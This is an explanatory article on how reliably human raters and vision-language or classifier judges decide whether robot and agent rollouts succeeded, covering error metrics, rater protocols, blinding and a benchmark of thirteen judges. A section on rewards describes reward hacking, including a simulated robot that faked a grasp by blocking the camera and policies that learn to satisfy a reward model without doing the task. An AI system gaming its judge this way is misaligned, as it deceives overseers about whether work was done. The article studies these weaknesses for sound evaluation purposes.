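# How reliably people and cameras judge whether a robot or software agent has completed its task

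## What a judge of task completion sees and how its mistakes are counted

A robot's success rate is the share of its attempts at a task that complete it. Researchers report the same figure for software agents, which are programs that operate a computer on someone's behalf, for example by clicking through a web shop to place an order. To produce this figure, a person or machine acting as the judge reviews each rollout, a recording of one attempt from start to finish, and labels it "success" or "failure". Judges make mistakes that affect the success rate, and a reader cannot detect them from the final number.

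One task will serve as the example: a robot arm has the instruction "put the peg in the hole".

### From the peg to the verdict

When the arm stops moving, the peg may stand in the hole at some depth, lean against the rim, or lie on the table. The positions of the peg, the board and the gripper make up the state of the world, and success at this task depends only on that state.

A camera records only part of that state, a condition engineers call partial observability. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual notation. The world is in a state s, and the cameras deliver an observation O(s), a stack of colour images with one per viewpoint. Given the instruction and a sequence of these observations, the judge has to classify the sequence as success or failure. Suppose a seated peg and a peg stuck just short of its seat produce the same images, so that O(s) = O(s′)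 although only one of the two states is a success. No judge can tell them apart from those images alone.

Near-identical images of this kind arise easily. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests robots around the clock with hardly any human help, using camera images of 256 by 256 pixels. If an image of that size covers a table half a metre wide, one pixel spans about two millimetres. A peg that stops two millimetres short then differs from a seated one by a single pixel, and by less when the camera looks straight down. The gripper may also hide the hole. *InsertionNet 2.0* (2022) describes an insertion robot with two symmetric cameras, so that when something blocks one view, the other stays clear.

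The simplest use of the verdict is as an evaluation score. Zhou and colleagues run a robot's control program 50 times on a task and report the fraction of successes. When they checked one batch of 50 by hand, they found that three failed trials had been counted as successes, which raised the score by six percentage points.

A verdict can also filter training data. Many robots learn by imitating recordings, and someone has to pick the recordings worth imitating. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated peg insertion and collected 500 attempts that the robot's own check had flagged as successes. The simulator's record of where the peg really was showed that 159 of them, 31.8%, had failed. A robot that learned from this pool would copy roughly one bad insertion for every two good ones. (Bedi had shifted the pegs and varied the friction to provoke failures, so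 the share is no estimate for robots in ordinary use.)

The verdict can also determine whether the robot tries again. The robot in *Zero-Shot Peg Insertion* (2025) succeeded on 33 of 60 first attempts, and on 53 of 60 when it could retry after a failure. The robot stops too early if the judge mistakes a failure for a success, and it goes back to a peg that is already inserted if the judge makes the opposite mistake.

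*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 150 automatic and human judges of robots, compares the effects of judging errors across different uses. When a judge filters training data, a wrong "success" means training on a failure. When it compares policies (robot control programs), an error can put the wrong version into service. When its verdict is used as a reward in training, an error can teach the robot to satisfy the judge without doing the task.

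### Kinds of judge

A human rater on site has the best evidence because she can bend down, look from the side and press on the peg. But she has to be there, and Zhou and colleagues note that evaluating a single robot model, OpenVLA, took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour.

A human rater who works from recordings can watch them later and replay the decisive moment repeatedly, but cannot move the camera. How much this matters depends on who filmed the video. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labeled 200 videos that robot hobbyists and laboratories had posted online, and found 65 too ambiguous to judge.

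A trained classifier is a model that has learned to answer one question about one scene. Zhou and colleagues built theirs by steering the robot manually for less than ten minutes, saving about 1,000 images of success and failure, and tuning an existing model on questions such as "Is the drawer open?". The classifier takes little computing power to run, but it is not trained to judge any other task.

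A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so the same model can judge tasks involving pegs, drawers and laundry. VLMs and trained classifiers overlap, since Zhou and colleagues' classifier started as a VLM. Chen's RoboJev receives the instruction, ten frames spread over the attempt and the last frame from any additional camera. It returns a probability of success, and 0.5 or higher counts as a "success".

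A state check reads the outcome from sensors, a simulator or a program's data, and uses images only as support, if at all. For the web-shop agent, it could query the shop's database to see whether the order exists with the right item and address. For the peg, *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports a robot that used its own arm to measure how deep each peg sat. Three pegs had gone in 20.8, 19.7 and 21.0 mm, out of a possible 21.8 mm, and images confirmed that they stood upright.

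State checks have weaknesses too. Wan and colleagues point out that a simulator reports an object's exact position, whereas on real hardware the position has to be estimated. A check may also read the wrong part of the state. The flag that let 159 failures through in Bedi's simulation, a state check of sorts, read the arm's joints but not the peg.

### Three sources of error

Some errors begin before the robot moves, because the success criterion is vague. "In the hole," for example, doesn't specify a depth. All three of the pegs just described pass if the required depth is 19 mm, but one fails if it is 20 mm. Without a written rule, two careful raters with a perfect view can disagree without either being wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore set precise criteria for the human raters whose judgments they used as a reference. The drawer had to be open by at least 1.5 cm, the toy eggplant had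 to lie fully inside the sink, and the cloth had to be folded at least a quarter of the way across. Sometimes the criterion must also cover what happens during the attempt. During the work on the peg challenge, an operator set a peg upright after it had toppled following a failed attempt, and only a rule can settle whether a run with such help would count.

Other errors arise because the evidence does not show the outcome. Even with a precise criterion, such as 20 mm, the video may end with the gripper blocking the view of the hole. The judge then needs another camera, a sensor, or permission to answer "cannot tell", because studying the same video more closely will not reveal the outcome.

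The third source is a judge that misreads evidence that shows the outcome. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, to score rollouts from 1 to 5. The model gave a 2 to a rollout in which the robot pulled a drawer open as instructed. It gave a 5 to another in which the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel when the video ended. People who watched the same videos could see both mistakes.

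The three call for different fixes, but the usual statistics lump them together. These statistics compare a judge's verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts that somebody has declared correct. A reference label is usually a person's opinion, formed under the same vague criterion or from the same poor video. Wan and colleagues note that researchers report that person's error rate far less often than the judge's agreement with that person. Dropping the doubtful cases helps only partly, because the result may not apply to them. Chen computed accuracy on the 135 clear videos and rightly declined to extend the result to the other 65.

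### Counting the mistakes

A judge can mistake a failed rollout for a success (a false success) or a successful rollout for a failure (a missed success). Recall is the share of successful rollouts that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of failed rollouts that it rejects.

Counting correct verdicts can give a misleading picture of how reliable a judge is. In an invented set of 100 attempts at the peg task, 20 succeed and 80 fail. A judge that answers "failure" every time without looking is right 80 times, and could match or beat one that looks at the recording and makes some errors.

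| | Successes accepted (of 20) | Failures rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "failure" | 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
| Looks at the recording | 18 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The judge that never looks and always answers "failure" is useless, yet its plain accuracy is 80%, higher than the other judge's 78%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is only (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, the expected score from tossing a coin whatever the mix of successes and failures. Published accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. In *FailBench*, a comparison of camera-based judges, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) traced the published 80.6% accuracy of a model called RoboFAC-7B to a test set with 79.7% failures. On a balanced set, the model rejected all 30 failures and 28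 of the 30 successes.

Precision is the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are correct. The judge that looks gives 38 such verdicts, 18 correct and 20 wrong, so its precision is 18/38, or 0.47. It would also report a success rate of 38% for a robot that succeeds 20% of the time. If the same judge, with the same recall and specificity, assesses a better robot with 80 successes and 20 failures, it accepts 72 of the successes and 5 of the failures. Its precision rises to 0.94, and the success rate it reports, 77%, is slightly too low. Because precision depends on how often the robot succeeds as well as on the judge, readers need the robot's true success rate to interpret it.

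The invented judge resembles the detector in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), which correctly identified 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones. With success as the "positive" result, that is a recall of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.76. The paper also reports a "false-positive rate" of 9%, but there the positive result is a failure, because the detector was built to find failures. The 9% is therefore the rate of missed successes, or successes judged as failures. The rate of false successes, or failures judged as successes, was 24%. Papers in this field use both conventions, so readers need to check which event "positive" refers to.

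Many judges return a score between 0 and 1, and the verdict depends on the threshold for counting a score as a success. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked success scores higher than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. Suppose two successfully seated pegs score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failed attempts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means that the scores rank successes above failures no better than chance. A judge with a high AUROC can still give wrong verdicts if the threshold is badly chosen. If it scores every failure 0.6 and every success 0.8, its AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the failures too.

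Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce. Let p_o be the share of rollouts on which they agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree if each assigned its usual number of successes at random. Then kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), so 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that always answers "failure" agrees with the reference on 80% of the rollouts, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. For the judge that looks, p_o is 0.78 and p_e is 0.57, so kappa is 0.49. Kappa treats both judges alike and does not assume that either is right, so it suits comparing two human raters.

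### When the verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict shapes the robot's behaviour. The policy turns camera images into movements, with some randomness. It attempts the task many times, the judge scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the movements in high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle then repeats. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. When the score comes from a model that reads images and an instruction, researchers call the judge a visual reward model. The adjustment depends on the score and not on the peg itself, so a false success strengthens the wrong movements and, as Lee and colleagues add, a missed success weakens the signal for the right ones.

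The procedure also changes which failures the judge sees. Suppose a robot early in its training tries 100 times to put a peg in a hole. In 10 attempts the peg is seated, in 10 it is wedged beside the hole but looks seated, and in 80 the arm never gets near the hole. A judge that accepts the seated and wedged pegs and rejects the rest has a recall of 1, a specificity of 80/90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.94. If the robot is then trained on these verdicts, seating and wedging earn the same reward, so both can become more common, until perhaps 45 pegs are seated, 45 are wedged and 10 attempts get nowhere. The judge's standard has not changed, but its specificity is now 10/55 and its balanced accuracy 0.59, and it reports a 90% success rate when the true rate is 45%.

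Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training score without doing the intended task. Robots can find forms of it that no test set contained. In 2017, for example, a simulated robot appeared to grasp an object by holding its gripper between the object and the camera. Wan and colleagues found that every agreement rate in their survey came from rollouts that nobody had optimized against the judge, and they conclude that such rates overstate how useful a judge is for training.

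Luo and colleagues measured this blind spot directly, on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of several. Before any training against it, the reward model Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850. The AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance, when the only failures counted were attempts that opened the wrong drawer. These attempts made up only about one in six failures at that stage, too few to lower the overall AUROC much.

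## Human raters: setting the criterion, collecting verdicts and measuring agreement

Measuring Robometer's errors on attempts that opened the wrong drawer required knowing which drawer each attempt had opened. With real robots, this information often comes from human raters. The quality of their verdicts depends on a series of decisions, whether the verdicts are used as the score itself or as reference labels. Evaluators have to make the first of these decisions before the robot moves.

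### Writing the criterion

The wording of the success criterion can move a success rate a long way. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, built 97 simulated tasks in which a direct way to reach the goal creates a hazard. In one of them a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a white bottle is resting against the can. A robot that simply takes the can lets the bottle fall, and a check on the can's final position still reports a success. Given the plain instruction, four policies reached the stated goal in 33.7% of rollouts. They reached it without breaking the task's safety rule in only 9.8%. Either number could appear in a table under "success rate". (The gap is probably wider than in everyday use, because every task contains a trap on purpose.)

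The criterion also has to specify when to judge the outcome. An orange that the robot drops from too high may touch the plate, satisfy the rule, and then roll off. SafeStage therefore lets the simulation run for five more seconds after the robot reaches the goal, with the arm held still, and checks the scene again. Human raters need a similar rule, or some may judge the orange when it lands and others after it has rolled off.

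Some tasks need a list of success conditions. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tested policies for a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, partly on gallbladder tissue from pigs. In the task "apply first clip", a rollout succeeds only if the left arm pulls on the gallbladder, the clip applier closes around the correct tube, and the clip stays on the tube when the applier opens again.

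Their raters also faced an unusual edge case because they were watching footage from a video model, which predicts what the robot's commands would do so that researchers can test a policy without the robot. Such footage sometimes breaks the laws of physics, as when a gripper passes through an object. The rule was to count an anomaly as a failure only if it stood in for a poor action by the policy. This is sensible, but raters have to guess what would have happened in reality, and careful people can guess differently.

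Raters can change their criterion partway through when they see a case they hadn't anticipated. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked twelve people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a simulated arm putting cans into bins, and then interviewed them. One participant at first held that the robot must not knock a can over, because it would probably be unable to pick it up afterwards. After seeing the robot push a can down and grasp it, he gave this principle less weight, so his later verdicts used a different criterion from his earlier ones.

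A pilot batch takes little effort and helps protect against this. The raters judge a few dozen rollouts, write down every case that made them hesitate, and agree on a ruling for each. They then discard the pilot verdicts and start again with the final text. For the peg task, the rulings would cover the minimum depth, how far the peg may lean, the time limit, whether a second attempt counts, and what happens when an operator touches the peg. They should also cover when a rater may answer "cannot tell".

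### On site or from a recording

On-site raters have an advantage partly because they can use touch. Lyu and colleagues' participants said they would have considered contact force, but a video does not show it. *Humans can visually judge grasp quality and refine their judgments*, a study of human rather than robot grasps, reports that people can judge a grasp by eye and judge it better when they also see and feel it carried out.

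Recordings let several people judge the same rollout independently and months apart, and make it easier to hide which robot or policy they are watching. But raters can't see what the camera missed. SafeStage used human labels of rendered videos, and warns that brief contacts, small clearances and subtle changes of geometry may be hard to see in them. Its simulator registers a contact when the force exceeds 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a ten-gram object, for several frames in a row. A person watching a video is unlikely to notice such a light touch unless something moves.

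The on-site operator can judge each rollout before resetting the scene, taking a measurement where the criterion calls for one, and a second rater can judge the recording afterwards. If the two disagree mainly on rollouts where the gripper blocked the view, the camera is probably the cause. This comparison adds little work, because the operator has to be present to reset the scene anyway, and it measures how much is lost by judging from the recording for that task and camera position.

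### Where people look when they judge a grasp

*Visual cues used to evaluate grasps from images* (Sundberg, Litwinczyk and colleagues, 2016) tested people's judgments of robot grasps against a record of which grasps had held. Participants saw two pictures of a robot hand grasping an object, one from the front and one from the side, and rated from 1 to 5 how successful the grasp would be. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

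Most of the participants' wrong predictions were false successes, in which they expected a grasp to hold but it failed. This imbalance was greater for grasps ranked as human-like.

The eye-tracking data suggest a reason. Earlier research on human grasping had found that people picking up an object look at places such as its centre line, its top and the points where their fingers touch it. The participants looked at the centre line and the top, but they looked at the robot's fingers, wrist and arm instead of the contact points. They used the first picture mainly to establish the object's location and shape, and the second to check the position of the robot's fingers and wrist.

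Whether a grasp holds depends heavily on where the fingers touch the object and how hard they press. The participants seem to have judged instead whether the hand's pose looked plausible. A human-like grip easily looks plausible, even if the fingertips are about to slip. This is an interpretation of the gaze data, but it fits the result for human-like grasps well.

The experiment does not show how often raters misjudge finished rollouts, because its participants predicted outcomes from still images, whereas a rater of a recording usually sees whether the object leaves the table. The proportion of errors that are false successes also depends on the mix of good and bad grasps, as well as on the people judging them. For example, a rater who misjudges 20% of good grasps and 20% of bad ones has no bias. If 70 of 100 grasps are bad, that rater still produces 14 false successes and 6 missed successes,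 so 70% of the errors are false successes. The stronger tilt toward false successes for human-like grasps is harder to explain by the mix of grasps, unless human-like grasps also failed more often than the rest.

The gaze data suggest asking raters about the place that decides the outcome. "Does the rim of the peg touch the board?" directs the eye better than "Did it work?". A related thesis, *Analyzing Human Gaze Patterns During Grasping Tasks To Advance Robotic Grasping* (Allani, 2016), found that people judged grasps from images more effectively when the camera angle clearly showed the features they were looking for. But people do not necessarily look for the features that matter, so a clear view of the ones they look for may not be enough.

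### Hiding which system is on trial

A researcher who has spent six months on a new policy will be tempted to see a leaning peg as seated. Blinding removes the temptation by hiding from the rater which policy produced the rollout.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies this across a network of seven universities that all use the same type of robot arm. An evaluator at one university requests two policies from a central server, which draws them at random from a pool. The evaluator then arranges a scene, writes an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. The policies run on remote computers, and the evaluator sees only their network addresses. Because evaluators choose the task without knowing which policies will attempt it, they cannot pick one that suits a policy they favour.

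That protection is important in RoboArena because evaluators have a stake in the results. They earn a credit for every comparison they run, and they can spend credits on comparisons of their own policies against others in the pool.

Even with blinding, an evaluator who knows a policy well may recognise it by how it moves, for example if it often hesitates before closing the gripper. Blinding also doesn't stop raters from clicking at random to collect credits, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system's resistance to deliberate tampering.

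With recordings, the same precaution takes a few lines of code that rename the files and shuffle their order. Shuffling also guards against drift in a rater's standard, which would look like a difference between the policies if she saw all of policy A on Monday and all of policy B on Friday.

Raters who supply reference labels should not see the automatic judge's verdict either. In SafeStage, reviewers saw the video and the written safety requirement, but not the automatic result, and answered "safe" or "unsafe". If they had seen the result, they might have deferred to it in doubtful cases, which would have raised the measured agreement without the automatic judge being any more accurate.

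### A yes or no, a grade or a preference

A binary verdict is the most direct measure of how often a robot succeeds, and its statistics are simple, but it leaves out how the robot did the task. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, by Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), three experts graded how well the robot had carried out each of 908 rollouts that had passed an automatic check of the final state. Many were done poorly, with robots colliding with objects or dropping them repeatedly before finishing, and in some cases the success looked like luck. This information would matter to a buyer and to anyone planning to train another robot on those recordings.

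Grades need a definition for every step on the scale. RoboArena asks for a progress score from 0 to 100, in proportion to the furthest point the policy reached. If raters apply this literally, a robot that seats the peg and then drags it out again keeps its high score. It would score close to zero if they graded the final state instead. Either rule is acceptable, but raters have to know which one applies.

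RoboArena's evaluators also state which of the two policies they preferred and explain why in their own words. They regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Preferences therefore reflect differences that the score misses. They may also reflect differences unrelated to completing the task, because Atreya and colleagues let each evaluator decide what "better" means. All twelve participants in Lyu and colleagues' study put either safety or efficiency first, so two conscientious raters could compare a fast, rough rollout with a slow, careful one and choose opposite winners.

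Statisticians commonly use the Bradley-Terry model to turn preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that raters prefer A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Equal strengths give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 10 to every policy's strength changes no prediction. The strengths are therefore only relative, and a policy can top the ranking while failing at nearly everything if the others do worse.

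The basic model also assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions, but in RoboArena each evaluator invents tasks. A task that is trivial or hopeless for both policies gives little evidence about which is better. Atreya and colleagues extended the model with hidden task types. Each type has its own difficulty and its own advantage or handicap for each policy, and the fitting procedure infers all of these from the preferences alone.

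They then checked the resulting ranking against an exhaustive one, for which evaluators scored all seven policies on every task, 4,284 rollouts in total. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons came closer to this exhaustive ranking than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This is useful evidence that a modest number of ratings can stand in for a large one. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because the exhaustive ranking averages progress scores from the same evaluators in the same scenes, so any error they all shared would affect both rankings.

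Preferences suit a laboratory that has to decide which of two versions to keep, but anyone who needs to know whether a robot can be left alone with the task needs a verdict on completion. Collecting both a score and a preference for the same rollout, as RoboArena does, takes only a few seconds more.

### Rating a share of the rollouts twice

Raters get tired, and their attention wanders. Participants in a study by Lyu and colleagues described this after about 15 minutes, and real evaluations run much longer. In a second experiment, 42 people each compared 105 pairs of rollouts. Some used a plain interface, and the others used one that marked key moments in the videos, highlighted unusual features and gave feedback on the rater's consistency. Those with the added features labeled more consistently and noticed more details, but took significantly longer.

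To find out how consistent an evaluation's verdicts are, a second person has to rate some of the rollouts from the same evidence, under the same written criterion and without seeing the first verdict. The sample should be random, because agreement will look too low if the first rater picks out the doubtful cases and too high if she leaves them out. If two raters agree 90% of the time, the uncertainty is about eight percentage points either way with 50 rollouts and about four with 200. Slipping a few rollouts back into the first rater's queue also helps show whether her standard has shifted.

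Published agreement figures come in several forms, and their designs matter as much as their values. In SafeStage the comparison was between reviewers and the automatic check, on 240 rollouts. With a safety violation as the "positive" result, the check had a precision of 95.81% and a recall of 98.77%. Only one set of counts fits the percentages that the paper gives for the three groups of tasks and for the total:

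| | Reviewers: unsafe | Reviewers: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check: violation | 160 | 7 |
| Automatic check: no violation | 2 | 71 |

The reviewers and the automatic check agreed on 231 of 240 rollouts (96%), and Cohen's kappa was high, at 0.91. The evidence is weaker for the 80 rollouts in which the hazard was present from the start, like the bottle resting against the can. The check's precision on these was 97.33% and its recall 100%, but the reviewers had called only seven of them safe, and the check flagged two of those seven. Seven rollouts are too few to show whether the check can recognise safe behaviour in such scenes.

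In the surgical study, Zbinden and colleagues had two raters label 720 generated videos of suturing tasks, such as picking up a needle and tying a knot. The videos covered three policies, each at two stages of training, with ten attempts at each of four tasks and three videos of each attempt. The raters' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.811.

The ICC splits the variation in a set of scores into a part that comes from real differences between the things scored, a part that comes from some raters being stricter than others, and a remainder of noise. It is the first part divided by the total:

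ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_raters + σ²_noise)

If the three parts are 80, 5 and 15, the ICC is 0.80. A rater who scores everything ten points higher than her colleague lowers this version of the ICC, although the ordinary correlation between their scores would still be 1. The same two raters would also get a lower ICC on policies that all perform about equally well, because there would be less real variation between the policies.

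Zbinden and colleagues then compared a trained video classifier with the human labels and obtained an ICC of 0.836, about as much agreement as the two people had with each other. The classifier may be good enough for ranking policies, but this result does not prove that it can replace a rater. The human success rates are averages over both raters, which makes them less noisy than one person's verdicts. If the classifier's ICC refers to those averages, the classifier had an easier target than either rater did. The comparison also appears to use success rates rather than verdicts on single videos. If a rater accepts five of ten videos and the classifier accepts the other five, both success rates are 50% even though the two disagree on every video.

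### What agreement leaves out

Two raters who see the same blocked view tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a camera films 100 attempts at the peg task from straight above. The peg plainly misses the hole in 60 attempts, is seated in 25, and is stuck just short of its seat in 15. From above, a stuck peg looks seated, so two careful raters both accept 40 attempts and reject 60. Their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but the robot's true success rate is 25%, not 40%, and a third careful rater watching the same video would make the same error.

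A little algebra shows what double rating can and cannot detect. On a task with a definite outcome, whenever two raters disagree about a rollout, exactly one of them is wrong. Let d be the share of rollouts on which they disagree, and c the share on which both are wrong. Their average error rate is then

average error = d/2 + c

Rating each rollout twice measures d. If two raters disagree on 12% of the rollouts, their average error rate is at least 6%. High agreement shows that the criterion is clear and that the raters apply it in the same way, but c can't be estimated from the verdicts alone. In the peg example, c is 15% even though d is zero. Estimating c requires checking what happened to the peg by other means, such as a depth gauge.

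In seven of SafeStage's nine disagreements, the automatic check, which reads forces and positions from the simulator, reported a violation that the reviewers had not marked. In the other two, only the reviewers marked a violation. People overlooking light touches in a video would produce this pattern, but so would a threshold that is too strict, and nine cases are too few to establish that people overlook them. The paper sensibly treats its human labels as a check on visual consistency, not an error-free record of the physics.

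In the surgical study, the shared error came from the footage. The raters' verdicts on the generated videos gave success rates that were, on average, 14 percentage points higher than the policies achieved on the real robot. The video model tends to show successes, and may, for example, show a needle snapping into a misaligned gripper. Two raters who see the needle in the gripper will rightly agree that the video shows a success. The classifier judged the same footage, and its estimates were 15 points too high.

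### Settling disagreements

The best way to resolve a disputed rollout depends on why the raters disagree. A majority vote works well against slips of attention. If three raters each err on 10% of rollouts, independently of one another, the majority errs on 2.8%. This calculation doesn't apply when the errors are not independent. For example, all three raters will mark the task as complete if a peg is stuck but looks seated.

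Voting can also hide why labels disagree. For the gallbladder tasks, Zbinden and colleagues generated three videos of each attempt, had two people rate each video, and counted the attempt as a success if more than half of the six labels were positive. An attempt with three positive labels therefore counts as a failure. One rater may have been lenient on all three videos, or the video model may have produced different outcomes on different runs. Evaluators can tell which happened only if they keep the individual labels.

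If raters saw the same thing but read the criterion differently, a vote would only hide the ambiguity in the criterion. It is better to add a rule that resolves the ambiguity and apply it to every rollout it affects, including those on which the raters agreed. If one rater noticed something the other missed, they can usually settle the disagreement in a minute by watching that moment together, although the less senior rater may give way because of rank rather than evidence. Evaluators should calculate agreement from the verdicts raters gave before any such discussion.

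If the evidence does not show the outcome and nobody can add another view or a measurement, the verdict stays at "cannot tell" and the success rate can only be given as a range. With 60 successes, 30 failures and 10 undecided rollouts, the rate lies between 60% and 70%. Dropping the undecided rollouts would give 67%, which is right only if they succeeded as often as the others.

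## How accurate camera-based judges of robots are

Most laboratories do not have time to rate every robot attempt by hand, so many use a model to judge success from camera images. Chen's RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per attempt and costs roughly 19 cents in computing per thousand attempts. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a type of robot arm in its training data, and 78.2% on recordings from laboratories and robots that were not in that data. On precise assembly tasks, even good camera-based judges have done little better than chance.

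### A classifier for a single scene

The classifier in AutoEval works because Zhou and colleagues keep the camera's view nearly constant, using a stationary camera and a lamp over each robot to steady the lighting. They label each of the roughly 1,000 training images by hand with the answer to a fixed question. At the sink, for example, the possible answers are "sink", "basket" and "invalid". "Invalid" covers mishaps such as an eggplant lying out of reach, so that the system can call a person.

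Zhou and colleagues start from PaliGemma, an open VLM with three billion parameters, and train a small set of added weights until the model gives the labeled answers. They then test this classifier on about 100 new images and on live footage while someone steers the robot. They use it only if its accuracy exceeds 95%. Otherwise, they add the images it got wrong to the training set and train again.

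During an evaluation, the policy acts for a fixed number of steps (70 for the drawer task), and the classifier judges only the last frame. The last frame is usually enough for a drawer, which stays open once opened, but it cannot show how the scene got that way. Zhou and colleagues trace the three false successes in their hand-checked batch to the program that resets the scene between trials, which had failed to put the eggplant back, so the next trial apparently began with the task already done.

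Published success counts from AutoEval and from human raters cover six policies on five tasks, with 50 rollouts per combination. Over 1,500 rollouts, AutoEval counted 408 successes and the raters 379. AutoEval's count matches the raters' in 18 of the 30 combinations, is higher in ten and is lower in two, so its errors tend to be false successes.

AutoEval's counts match the raters' for all twelve combinations with the eggplant. The differences come from the drawer and the cloth, where success means passing some point on a continuous scale. In 50 attempts at folding the cloth by a policy called Open π0, AutoEval counted 12 successes and the raters counted 3. The raters required a fold at least a quarter of the way across, whereas the classifier was asked only whether the cloth was "folded or unfolded", which may have been a looser standard.

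The success rates from the two methods correlate at 0.942, so AutoEval ranks policies well. It would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether Open π0 can fold cloth, because the two success rates for that task, 24% and 6%, would lead to different decisions.

### A general model with an instruction

A general judge has to find out from the prompt what the task was. Chen's program puts the ten frames and any extra final views in order, then adds the instruction and a rule: the robot must have completed the task by the end of the recording, so a dropped object, a wrong position or an unfinished attempt counts as a failure. RoboJev then assigns one number to the answer "true" and another to the answer "false". If these are z₁ and z₀, the probability of success is, apart from a negligible correction,

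p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀)/T))

Equal numbers give 0.5, and a lead of 1 for "true" gives 0.75. The temperature, T, controls how much a given lead raises the confidence. Chen set it to 0.9 after fitting it on separate recordings.

Several of an evaluator's choices can change the verdict, including how much of the attempt to show the judge. Ten frames of a one-minute attempt are almost seven seconds apart, so a spill or a collision can happen between them and be missed. Showing only the last frame leaves out even more. On the unfamiliar robots, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.890 with the full set of frames and 0.776 with final frames alone.

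Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues on clips of the PickPlace-Can task. With a generic instruction, a VLM accepted 26.1% of the failures as successes. After the researchers tuned the instruction on three demonstrations, it accepted none, but it recognised only 68.8% of the successes. The stricter judge is better only if false successes matter more than missed ones.

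A threshold that suits one set of recordings may not suit another. In Chen's test, the reward model Robometer had an AUROC of 0.818 on the unfamiliar robots, so it usually scored successes above failures. But with the threshold at 0.5, its balanced accuracy was only 59.8%. A few dozen labeled rollouts from those robots would have been enough to find a better threshold.

### Thirteen judges on fourteen sources

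Testing a judge on recordings from the same project as its training data shows little about how well it will do elsewhere. For FailBench (September 2026), Navasardyan and colleagues therefore collected 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) from fourteen public sources, twelve with real robots and two with simulated ones. The tasks include household chores, clipping cables, moving objects between bins and assembling small parts. The success labels come from the original sources.

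Three-quarters of the failures were unintentional and happened while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. For the rest, someone made the mistake on purpose or altered a recording of a successful attempt. Staged failures like these can contain traces that a judge learns to recognise, so it may do well on them without being able to spot ordinary failures.

The team inspected about a quarter of the collection's samples and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. They also left out the middle grades that some sources use for partly successful attempts. Both steps make the labels more trustworthy, but they remove some of the cases that are hardest to judge, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on everyday footage.

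Six of the thirteen judges are general VLMs, two are models trained for robot work in general, and five are specialised failure detectors. Each judge used the prompt and settings its developers recommended, where these existed. Judges that accept video got the whole clip, and the others got 32 frames. The scores below are balanced accuracies, so 0.50 is chance. The mean excludes one of the fourteen sources because it contains only failures.

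| Judge | Kind | Mean | Assembly source | Easiest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | general | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | general | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Guardian | failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
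| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | general | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detector | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The best mean, Gemini 3 Flash's, corresponds to roughly one wrong verdict in four, but the model's scores range from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source. A developer who tested it only on the easiest source would have reported that it was right nine times out of ten.

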